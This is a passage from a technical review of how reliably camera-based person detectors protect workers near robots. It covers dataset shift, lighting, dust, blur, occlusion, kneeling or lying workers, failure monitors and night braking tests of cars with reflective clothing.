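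Crowding also differs widely between datasets. Caltech has on average 0.32 people per image, CityPersons 6.47 and CrowdHuman 22.64, so a network trained on Caltech has few examples of people who partly hide one another. Clothing varies with climate and season too, and Caltech's ten hours of driving in Los Angeles presumably include few people in winter coats.

A detector can appear to miss a person because the test dataset draws boxes differently from the training dataset. Caltech and CityPersons use boxes with fixed proportions, whatever the person's pose. Suppose the width is always 40% of the height. A detector trained on such boxes would draw one 80 pixels wide around a worker 200 pixels tall, even if an outstretched arm made the worker 180 pixels wide. If the test dataset's box includes the arm, the overlap is 0.44, which is too little for a test that requires 0.5. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset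 Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) also names labelling policy and object size as likely causes of drops in accuracy across datasets, but found sharp drops even when it counted only the kinds of object that both datasets label.

Like AP, the log-average miss rate can hide a general fall in confidence scores, because researchers recalculate its nine thresholds for each test dataset, whereas a safety device keeps the threshold its manufacturer chose. Feifel and colleagues found that the best threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design.

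### Training first on more varied pictures

One remedy is to pretrain the network on a large, varied dataset and then continue training on images closer to the intended use. Hasan and colleagues trained first on Wider Pedestrian, which combines street views with surveillance camera images, and then on ECP. In their 2022 study, they added a final step with training images from the dataset used for testing. The table gives the miss rates of Cascade R-CNN. "Mostly hidden" means that 20% to 65% of the person is visible.

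| Training pictures | Caltech | CityPersons | CityPersons, mostly hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test collection's own | 6.2% | 11.2% | 37.0% |
| Wider Pedestrian | 3.2% | 16.0% | 57.4% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then ECP | 2.5% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then ECP, then the test collection's own | 1.7% | 7.5% | 28.0% |

With pretraining, a detector trained only on other datasets did better on the reasonable subset of CityPersons than one trained only on CityPersons. Training on the other datasets in sequence also worked better than mixing Wider Pedestrian, CrowdHuman and ECP into a single training set, which gave a miss rate of 10.9%. MobileNet, a network small enough for embedded devices, also improved, with a miss rate of 12.0% when trained on CityPersons and 11.4% when trained on Wider Pedestrian and then ECP.

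The last row is the fairer comparison for a manufacturer, because a manufacturer could also pretrain a detector before adding pictures from a customer's site. Adding local pictures lowered the miss rate by a further 23% on CityPersons and 32% on Caltech. Even with all three steps, the miss rate for mostly hidden people was 28%.

Training on more images does not automatically make a detector work better on other datasets. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a new dataset of colour and infrared driving images, compared detectors trained on several datasets. Those trained on LLVIP performed poorly on other datasets, although LLVIP was far larger than most of them. The variety of the training images and their similarity to the new scene evidently matter as well as their number.

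### Large pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

A detector trained from scratch on one dataset of street scenes can fail badly on another. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) trained YOLOv7, a detector from 2022, on KITTI without pretraining. Its mAP for pedestrians was 88.0% on KITTI but 11.1% on BDD100K, a dataset of American driving scenes. YOLOv7 trained on BDD100K reached 67.3% there. This is the least favourable case, since manufacturers would normally start from a pretrained network.

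Newer detectors often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a vast number of general images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model from Meta whose weights stay fixed while researchers train a smaller detection network on top of it. The combination set a record on COCO, and its lead was especially clear on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual forms such as sketches and paintings. These scores combine all kinds of object, so they are only indirect evidence about detecting people.

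Grounding DINO detects objects that a user describes in words. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested it on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with fog added by computer, and compared it with a detector trained on the clear pictures. Grounding DINO scored higher on average across eight kinds of object (34.3% against 29.6%) but lower on people (33.4% against 38.9%).

The comparison favours the street detector, because its training pictures came from the same cameras and followed the same labelling rules. Grounding DINO had a stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, but it still did worse on people. On riders it did much worse, scoring 16.7% against 39.3%. Part of the gap on riders may come from the labels, since Cityscapes puts cyclists in a separate class and a general model may reasonably call a cyclist a person.

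Unfamiliar camera angles remain difficult for these models. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several text-guided detectors on aerial images without further training. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects and produced more than twice as many false detections as correct ones. Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when the researchers asked it to find all 80 kinds of object at once, though its results depended strongly on how they phrased the request. A ceiling camera is much closer to people than an aircraft, so these figures come from an extreme case.

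*2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) tested detectors on a new viewpoint by leaving all pictures from one of eight fixed roadside cameras out of training. The best detectors still performed well. Training from scratch lowered accuracy in the demanding tests, but choosing COCO or Open Images, both general image datasets, for pretraining made no consistent difference.

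By 2020, pretraining on varied data had removed most of the accuracy loss for detectors tested on streets similar to those they were trained on. Newer models extend this gain to more kinds of image, but they have not removed the need for local training images, and they detect people less well than their average scores suggest. Repeating Hasan and colleagues' tests with a model such as DINOv3 would show more directly how much of the gap remains.

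### From streets to factories

Few published tests seem to measure how well a detector trained on street or web images works in a factory or warehouse or on a construction site. The Fraunhofer experiment comes closest. Kurzidem and colleagues based their system on publicly available detectors and note that the people in most public datasets are walking or standing upright. They tested on deliberately hard scenes but did not report how the same detectors performed on comparable street scenes, so their miss rate does not measure the effect of moving from street to factory.

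*Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) describes detecting people below an industrial crane with a laser scanner, which records the scene as points in three dimensions. The team collected and labelled data at the site and used it to continue training existing detectors. This is good practice for cameras too, but the paper does not give the miss rate of a camera detector that has not been adapted to its site.

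A manufacturer could measure the effect using the method of the roadside study. It would train the detector on pictures from, say, nine halls and test it on pictures from a tenth, then repeat this, leaving out a different hall each time. If pictures from the same hall were used in both training and testing, the result would be too favourable, because the detector would already have seen the background, lamps and work clothes.

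Adapting the detector to each customer's hall would probably reduce misses further, as it did on CityPersons. But each site would then have a network with different weights, and the manufacturer could not simply reuse test results from another site. Feifel and colleagues found differences between training runs, which suggests that the manufacturer would at least have to set the threshold again and repeat the tests after every adaptation.

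## Poor light, glare, dust and degraded cameras

A detector trained on images from the hall where it works can still receive images unlike any in its training data if a lamp fails, steam drifts past the camera or dirt builds up on the lens. Researchers call this damage image corruption. It changes only the quality of the picture, while the worker, the background and the viewing angle stay the same.

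### Corruption benchmarks

To measure the effect, researchers take ordinary test pictures with hand-drawn boxes and let a computer spoil them by a controlled amount. The boxes stay valid because nobody in the picture has moved. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied this method to detectors. They used 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five severities, which gives 75 spoiled versions of every picture. Two figures summarise the results:

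mPC = average of the 75 scores on spoiled pictures

rPC = mPC / score on clean pictures

Faster R-CNN had an AP of 36.3% on clean COCO images and an average of 18.2% on corrupted ones, so it kept 50.2% of its clean performance (its rPC). The rPC was 60.4% on VOC and only 33.4% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. All these scores combine several object classes.

A detector can have a higher ratio of corrupted to clean AP and still perform worse. Training on COCO images that had all been repainted in the style of random paintings raised the ratio to 65.6%, but only because clean AP fell to 21.5%. This detector's AP on corrupted images was 14.1%, lower than the original detector's.

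Benchmarks with similar names may also differ in method. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), some versions apply every corruption to every picture, while others apply only one to each picture. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares many detectors only at the middle severity.

### A 2026 test on people

For a robot, the worst condition matters more than the average, because a hall can stay dusty or dark for a whole shift. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) reports results for each condition separately and for people only. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, of Flower Mound High School, published their code and all their results. They applied nine corruptions at three severities to drone pictures and set each detector's confidence threshold once, on clean pictures, as a manufacturer would.

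The table shows recall (the share of people found) at the highest severity. The images come from SARD, a collection in which actors play injured or lost people.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Sun glare on water | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| Motion blur | 39.8% | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
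| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At this severity, YOLOv11 kept an average of about 40% of its clean recall across all nine corruptions, ranging from 96% in rain to 0% in low light.

Most people in these pictures are between 32 and 96 pixels across, smaller than a worker near a robot would usually appear, and the severities do not correspond to measurements from real incidents. The absolute values are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a factory, but the differences between conditions are large enough to be informative.

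### Low light

A camera sensor counts the photons that reach each pixel. The count fluctuates at random by about its square root, so a count of 10,000 varies by 1% and a count of 450 by almost 5%. In a dark picture, this noise hides faint edges, such as the outline of dark overalls against a dark machine. A detector relies on such edges, so its scores for the person fall.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated three levels of light loss, equivalent to 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops, and included the added noise. Each stop halves the light.

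| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| 33% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| 13% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A lower threshold would not have helped at the darkest level, since the mAP, which covers all thresholds, was at most 0.1%. The simulation leaves the picture dark, whereas a real camera would lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal. In a workshop lit at 500 lux, a third of the light is about 165 lux, which a camera with automatic exposure should handle. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test whether darkness or noise caused the misses. If darkness was the main cause, brightening the picture would recover many of the missed people.

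Additional training on pictures darkened to the two milder levels helped a little at the darkest level, which was not used in training. Recall there rose from zero to 12.1% for Faster R-CNN, 5.9% for RT-DETR and 18.8% for YOLOv11. But the additional training also made RT-DETR worse by more than 3 percentage points in 17 of the 24 other corrupted conditions.

The gain did not carry over to real darkness. On 300 night pictures from drones over cities, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people before the additional training and 4 afterwards. Part of this failure may come from the unfamiliar scenes rather than the darkness, but the team did not test the same places by day to check.

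Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025), in *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, avoided that problem by also training on real night pictures. They used KAIST, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car, and kept one night sequence of about 3,500 pictures for testing. They trained each of three detectors three times, once on hand-drawn boxes and twice on boxes that another network had drawn on matching infrared pictures.

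RF-DETR, a transformer-based detector, did best: it found 36.9% of the people, and 72.2% of its boxes were correct. YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN found between 17.1% and 23.6%. Bouzoulas and colleagues conclude that none of these detectors can work reliably on its own. Some of the people marked by hand are hardly visible in the colour pictures, so no detector could have found all of them. Still, training on night images does not by itself solve the problem.

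The loss is smaller where lamps light the scene. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime American driving scenes, and its AP was 30.0% by day and 21.5% by night. Huang and colleagues filmed a person in ordinary clothes walking from 5 to 30 metres away and found that poor light shortened the range of stable detection by 2 to 5 metres. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the lost range in one to three seconds. A robot that only needs to detect people within a few metres might lose nothing, but a camera that watches a whole hall would detect an approaching worker later.

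### Glare, backlight and flicker

Too much light also destroys information. Each pixel has a maximum value, and everything brighter becomes the same white. When a worker stands in front of an open loading door, the camera shortens its exposure to suit the daylight, and the worker becomes a dark silhouette. His part of the picture is then as poor as it would be in a dim hall, although the picture as a whole is bright.

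A camera with a wide dynamic range reduces both effects. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes field trials in which the view included harsh sunlight and shaded indoor chutes. The camera could record brightness differences of 120 decibels, or a million to one, which significantly reduced overexposure. The team still recommends additional lamps. Their detector looked for belt damage, so the trials did not measure how often a detector misses people.

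Glare can also cause false alarms. In the AegisBench test, glare increased the number of false boxes drawn by Faster R-CNN from 33 to 655 in 862 pictures. At that rate, a detector processing ten pictures a second would draw between seven and eight false boxes every second. Raising the threshold enough to suppress them would cause more misses in every other condition.

Flicker comes from lamps that pulse with the mains, 100 times a second in Europe. Many cameras read their rows of pixels one after another, so with a short exposure some rows catch the lamp at its brightest and others at its dimmest, which leaves dark bands in the picture. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list banding among camera failures and note that it is most visible on dark colours. An exposure of one hundredth of a second, or a multiple of it,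 avoids the bands but may overexpose a bright scene. There seem to be no published measurements of how many people a detector misses because of flicker. The bands usually move from picture to picture, so they are more likely to delay a detection than to prevent it.

### Dust, smoke and steam in the air

Particles in the air weaken the light from a person and add scattered light of their own. A simple formula, which AegisBench also uses, describes both effects:

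I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

J is the true brightness of a point, t the share of its light that reaches the camera, A the brightness of the lit dust, and I the point's brightness in the picture. Suppose an overall has a brightness of 0.2, the wall behind it 0.6 and the dust 0.7. In the most severe dust in the test, t is about 0.24. The overall then appears at 0.58 and the wall at 0.68, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.1.

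The share of light that gets through the air, t, falls exponentially with distance, which favours cameras close to a robot. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on street scenes with simulated fog, and the densest fog lowered its AP from 36.4% to 18.7%. That fog lets through 37% of the light over 50 metres and 82% over 10 metres. The air would have to be about 14 times as dense with particles as that fog to match the most severe AegisBench dust over 5 metres. Air that dense could occur beside a grinding machine or a steam valve, but would rarely fill a whole hall.

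Loss of contrast predicts misses poorly. Simulated smoke and dust lowered image contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people in smoke and 5.8% in dust. Dust was worse than smoke in all 18 comparisons. The simulated dust is brown and grainy, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not know which of its properties causes the misses.

Measurements with real dust are scarce. *RB-Dust* (2023) tested a pretrained network on people at 10, 20 and 30 metres in several densities of dust. Using software to remove the dust from the pictures raised the mAP by up to 20%, but there were only five pictures for each density and distance. *Toolbox Spotter* (2021) describes a person detector in use at construction sites, mines, farms and factories. Its difficult test clips include blur and dust, but also people who are far away or almost completely hidden, so scores on those clips do not isolate the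 effect of dust.

### Motion blur and lost detail

Anything that moves during the exposure leaves a smear. If a worker 1.8 metres tall fills 200 pixels and walks at 1.6 metres per second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears him over about 6 pixels, which is small compared with his size. A moving camera is a bigger problem. If a mobile robot turns at 90 degrees per second and its camera has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, the same exposure smears the whole picture over about 21 pixels.

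In the AegisBench test, a blur of 16 pixels lowered recall on SARD to between 32.9% and 47.8%. On HERIDAL, which has larger pictures taken from high altitude, the same setting produced a blur of 100 pixels, longer than most of the people, and recall was at most 0.3%. The length of the blur relative to the person probably explains the difference, although the team did not test this directly. Cameras lengthen the exposure in poor light, so blur is worse in a dim hall.

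JPEG compression also loses detail. It divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards fine differences within them, which affects distant people most. Measurements of pixelation, which replaces groups of pixels with larger squares, give an idea of the possible damage. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa and colleagues, 2024) compared three text-guided detectors on COCO. At the mildest level of pixelation their APs were almost the same, between 23.3% and 24.8%, so a test at that level alone would have missed how much they differed at the severest, where Grounding DINO still had 9.9% and OWL-ViT 8.5%, but YOLO-World had only 0.6%.

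### Dirty, scratched and ageing cameras

Some airborne dust settles on the lens. In the conveyor belt trials, held where cement clinker is handled, heavy dust on the belt and the camera hid small holes and caused occasional misses. The team recommends air nozzles or wipers for cameras that run unattended. Dirt on a lens is far out of focus, so a small speck slightly weakens a wide area of the picture instead of blacking out a spot. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that mud can block a camera completely, while transparent dirt such as water drops is harder to detect because the background remains partly visible.

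Ceccarelli and Secci worked out how each part of a vehicle camera could fail. The failures include scratches, dirt, condensation and ice on the lens, dead pixels, heat damage, and bright lines caused by laser scanners, whose light can harm an image sensor. These lines are very rare, but driverless vehicles in factories often carry laser scanners. Ceccarelli and Secci then reproduced the failures in driving images, in 130 variants, and ran six detectors on them. Some failures clearly lowered the detectors' AP, while others had almost no effect.

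No reference data exist on how often each failure occurs. This is a serious gap for a safety rating, because nobody can calculate the failure rate from, for example, a lens fogging up in a customer's dairy.

A camera that has moved out of position can be dangerous even if the detector misses nobody. If someone knocks it 5 degrees to one side, the calculated position of anything 6 metres away shifts by about half a metre. The detector still draws a box around a worker inside the protective zone, but the control system can place him outside it.

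### Faults that a machine can notice

Software can easily detect an almost black picture or a covered lens by checking whether the average brightness and the amount of visible texture stay within normal limits. A separate light sensor can report a failed lamp. In either case the robot stops, as it would if a cable broke.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that reacts to a covered lens and to abrupt changes in light. The paper does not present it as a detector of blurred or moved cameras. It also shows that a setting meant to suppress alarms from rapid changes in brightness can make one of the monitor's two alarms impossible to trigger.

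Partial damage is more dangerous because the detector's output gives no warning. In the AegisBench test, the few remaining boxes mostly still fitted people well, but the other people had no box.

The detector's confidence scores are also a weak sign that a picture is degraded. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer institute IOSB measured how well different signals separate clean pictures from degraded ones. Their measure is the probability that a degraded picture receives a higher warning value than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A signal based on the detector's confidence reached 52.9% for the mildest corruption and 77.7% for the most severe.

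The team's own monitor did much better. It uses a small additional network that turns the detector's intermediate results into a list of numbers and is trained to produce similar lists for images corrupted in the same way. The monitor measures how far a new image's list is from the average list for clean images. It reached 88.6% for the mildest corruption and 97.1% for the most severe.

The monitor's results were weaker on real pictures of bad weather. In one collection they ranged from 68.9% for heavy snow to 78.8% for heavy rain, and training with simulated weather raised them to 71.9% and 86.7%. Becker and colleagues also warn that the monitor measures the quality of the picture, not the correctness of the detections. A sharp picture of a kneeling worker would raise no warning even if the detector missed him. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by training a monitor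 to predict whether the detector has missed a person.

The monitor in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) covers twelve kinds of damage but not misaligned lenses, dead pixels, failed colour channels or long-term ageing. The paper recommends adding the monitor to a safety system, not relying on it as a safety mechanism in its own right.

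Slow damage, such as dirt that stays on a lens for hours, gives software time to average its warning value over several minutes and avoid most false alarms. A burst of steam, however, may hide a worker before the average changes. *SoilingNet* (2019), which detects dirt on car cameras, lists possible responses: clean the lens, rely less on the affected parts of the image, or switch the functions off. Stopping is usually simpler for a robot than for a car in traffic. A manufacturer could also mount a life-size picture of a person in the camera's view and stop the robot whenever the detector fails to report it. This would test the whole system from lens to bounding box, but only at one place in the image.

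### Simulated and real conditions

Most of the figures above come from simulated damage, because it is easy to produce and allows exact comparisons. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested whether neural networks that do well on simulated damage also do well on real street pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. These networks label every pixel of a scene instead of drawing boxes around objects, so the results apply only indirectly to person detectors.

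Averaged over 15 simulated corruptions, the correlation with the real results was 0.759. It was 0.867 for snow alone, but 0.349 for fog and only 0.270 for simulated brightness compared with real night. The last value is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The 15 corruptions that Michaelis and colleagues popularized include no simulation of darkness, so a good average on them is poor evidence that a detector will work at night.

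A high correlation would show that the same networks do better in both tests, but all of them could still lose twice as much in reality as in simulation. The lamp experiment by Schack and colleagues showed how far a digital imitation can be from the real scene, even after a neural network had chosen the best settings. Simulations also usually apply one kind of damage at a time, whereas a dusty hall on a winter evening combines dust, dim lamps and long exposures.

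Real test pictures can make a detector look more robust than it is. Faster R-CNN kept 99.3% of its AP on driving scenes labelled "rainy", but Michaelis and colleagues point out that many of them show only a wet road. In a factory, a manufacturer can measure the effect of poor light directly by dimming the lamps in steps, recording the brightness with a light meter, and filming the same people at each step.

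## Crouching, lying, hidden and unusually dressed workers

A person detector can fail even on a sharp, well-lit picture if the person's outline differs from those it has learned. Near machines, this tends to happen when the danger is greatest. While a robot runs normally, most people walk past upright and at a distance. When it jams, somebody kneels beside it with his head at the height of the gripper. A worker who has fallen lies on the floor and cannot get out of the way. A worker carrying a large box has a poorer view of the robot and is partly hidden from the camera.

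Photographs seldom show workers who are crouching, lying down, hidden or unusually dressed, so these workers hardly affect a detector's average score. Suppose 2% of the people in a test set are kneeling, and the detector misses half of them but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 2%. But if half of the people who come within reach of a robot are kneeling, the detector misses about a quarter of the people within reach.

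### Kneeling and bending

The share of kneeling workers in real training data can be about as low as in this example. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, examined pictures collected for robots that work alongside solar construction crews. A program found the people, estimated their joint positions and grouped similar postures. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers made up 84 of the 3,762 people in the final collection, or 2.2%. The share was 0.95% in the company's own footage and 10.5% in construction pictures from elsewhere.

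Part of this scarcity probably comes from the program, which discards people whose joints it cannot locate precisely. Comparing the posture labels of kept and discarded people could not confirm this, because errors in the joints also produce false "kneeling" labels. The team therefore identified low postures in four other ways, for instance by the shape of the box. In their example pictures, a kneeling worker's box is 0.60 times as wide as it is high, and a standing worker's is 0.37 times. By these measures, low postures passed the filter only 26% to 66% as often as other postures. Nobody has checked the discarded pictures by hand, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A manufacturer that films more kneeling workers may still lose many of them in the same filter. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a person's box for training the detector even when the joint estimate fails.

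To test whether detectors miss such workers more often, the team rendered 200 construction scenes by computer and changed only the figures in them. A small YOLO detector, trained further on 200 real construction pictures, found 54.6% of the 968 figures when they stood upright. When the team gave the same figures postures from the site pictures, recall fell by 17 percentage points.

A kneeling person is also shorter in the image, so the team repeated the test with matched heights on 130 clearly separated figures. The recall gap between standing and kneeling figures was 29 points at natural size, 18 when the team shrank the standing figures and 25 when they enlarged the kneeling ones. Size explains only part of the loss. The absolute recall values are weak evidence about real workers, because replacing the original figures with new standing ones had changed recall by 17 points.

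### Lying on the floor

Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026), in *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, measured how well detectors work when a posture is missing from training. They recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying, indoors and outdoors, for rescue robots. They trained ten detectors twice, once with all the recordings and once without the lying people. The detectors draw three-dimensional boxes using a laser scanner, in some cases together with cameras. The table gives the AP for four of them.

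| Detector | All people, full training | All people, no lying people in training | Lying people, full training | Lying people, none in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 53.4% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| PV-RCNN | 38.6% | 39.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |
| BEVFusion | 60.5% | 54.8% | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| PaintFusion | 65.4% | 62.4% | 18.4% | 0.2% |

All ten detectors' AP for lying people fell to 0.3% or less. PV-RCNN's overall score rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the version that failed on lying people. In some of the failures, the detector may have drawn an upright box over a lying person, which would fail the overlap test but might still stop a robot.

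Even with lying people in the training data, none of the detectors exceeded 23.8% for them. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a small YOLO detector trained further on indoor pictures that include people lying or sitting on the floor. It found 96% of the people in abnormal postures and 98% of the others, but the test included only 360 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Enough suitable training pictures can evidently remove most of the weakness in a familiar setting, provided that developers anticipate the posture.

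### Half behind a pallet

A person is occluded when an object or another person hides part of them. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) found that YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones in KITTI's street scenes. In the published results that Feifel and colleagues list for ten detectors on CityPersons, the log-average miss rate ranged from 5.8% to 7.3% for people at least 90% visible, and from 32.6% to 53.3% for people less than 65% visible.

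Results from different datasets are hard to compare because the datasets define "heavy" occlusion differently. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) report in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* that it starts at 35% hidden in CityPersons and at 80% in EuroCity Persons. They therefore built a test set of 820 people and calculated what share of each body's surface was hidden, from 0 to 99%. Seven detectors generally kept finding people until about half the body was hidden, then found markedly fewer. RetinaNet's results worsened from 30% hidden. SSD kept finding people up to 60% hidden, but with roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN.

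Detectors also miss people more often when the lower body is hidden than when the upper body is. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities whose joints annotators had marked as visible or hidden. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or nose. A person with hidden knees usually has hidden ankles too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a single joint. The results are a concern for cameras at eye level, because a pallet or workbench hides the legs first. A ceiling camera would see over many such obstacles.

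A hidden lower-body joint raised the miss rate by about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN but by about 31 points for a small YOLOv12 without special training on pedestrians.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that posture affects how often detectors miss ordinary pedestrians. The detectors missed people with straight, closed legs 6.8 points more often than people with bent or spread legs, which suggests that someone standing still at a control panel is harder to detect than someone walking past. They missed people with a bent elbow 4.9 points less often, although only a quarter of the people had one. Rarity in the data therefore does not explain every difference, and a distinctive outline can help detection.

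Using several cameras reduces occlusion but does not eliminate it. *Multi-view Pose Fusion for Occlusion-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2024) reports large occlusions in every camera view of a real industrial robot cell.

Changes to the detector have helped little. Onyenweaku and colleagues artificially hid parts of people during training, which raised mAP by 4.1 points on difficult KITTI cases but did not improve it on CityPersons. Adding a depth map estimated from the image lowered accuracy, so the team used the depth estimate to recognise occlusion instead. In one picture, they estimated from a pedestrian's height that the person was 20.8 metres away, while the nearest surface inside the detection box appeared to be 13.6 metres away because something stood in front. This check works well for people the detector has found, but a robot would already be stopping for them.

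The control system needs a memory to account for people who are completely hidden. In *Detecting Invisible People* (2020), the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68% to 28% for hidden people. The paper proposes predicting where a person is going while they are hidden. A robot could more simply treat its zone as occupied until the cameras show that the person has left.

### Looking for hands, heads and legs

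A detector that fails to recognise a whole person behind a crate may still recognise a head or an arm. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS used this idea to build a monitor, described in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023). One network detects whole people, and a second detects eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and lower legs. If a detected body part lies mostly outside every box the first network has drawn around a person, the monitor warns that the first network has probably missed somebody.

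The team tested the monitor on 11,691 COCO pictures with people in them. For comparison, they replaced the body-part network with a second network for whole people. In a third version, a single network learned people and body parts together. The table gives the results for the detector YOLOX.

| Monitor | Pictures with at least one missed person | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
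| Second person detector | 3,221 | 646 (20%) | 110 |
| Separate body-part detector | 3,221 | 1,283 (40%) | 228 |
| One network for people and parts | 3,165 | 1,422 (45%) | 274 |

The second person detector probably did worst because its training had the same gaps as the first one's. Using body parts doubled the share of misses that the monitor detected. Joint training also nearly halved the number of pictures with a false person box, from 799 to 432.

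More than half of the pictures with a missed person still produced no warning. According to the paper's abstract, body parts reduce missed detections by factors of up to 9. That factor compares a monitor's score, the number of missed people found minus the number of phantom body parts, with the score of the weakest monitor, so it does not mean that the miss rate fell to a ninth. The single network also gave a false warning in about 3% of the pictures without a missed person. At ten pictures a second, that would be about one every three seconds, though the rate in an empty hall could be quite different.

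Fraunhofer IKS is cautious about the technique. Its product sheet *Dependable Person Detection* says that detectors can fail completely when a person is partly hidden or in an unusual posture. *Safety Net* describes the institute's camera system as an assistance system that works in addition to light barriers.

### Loads, helmets and protective suits

There is much less evidence on work clothing. *Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024) notes that most public datasets on protective equipment cover hard hats and safety clothing, and that only one of those it compares comes from a real industrial plant. These datasets are usually meant for checking whether workers are wearing the equipment. There seem to be no published measurements of how often detectors miss people in welding helmets or full protective suits.

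Body-part detection may not help with a full suit, because the suit changes the appearance of the head, hands and legs. A large box carried in front of the chest should be easier to handle, since the head and lower legs usually remain visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found an advantage for bent elbows, but this does not settle the question, because the bent-elbow group includes people only holding a phone.

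### Reflective strips that stopped cars from braking

The best evidence that ordinary clothing can cause misses comes from road tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models that brake automatically when they detect a pedestrian: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three use cameras, and two also have radar.

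At night, each car drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult-sized dummy on a crossing. The dummy entered from the near or far side of the road and wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. Street lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US authorities recommend 20 lux. The cars used low beams, with extra high-beam runs for the black outfit without street lighting. Each combination got three runs, or fewer if the result was already clear.

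The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows the cars' average speed reductions. An average below 100% means at least one collision.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
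|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |
| Subaru, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | not tested |
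| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in every outfit and at every light level. Reflective strips had the clearest effect. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black clothes, but it did not slow at all when strips were added. The reflective running jacket made the Honda perform worse and the Mazda sometimes perform better, so reflective material alone does not fully explain the failures. Kidd and Spivey suspect that strips on black clothes look like separate pieces rather than a complete human form.

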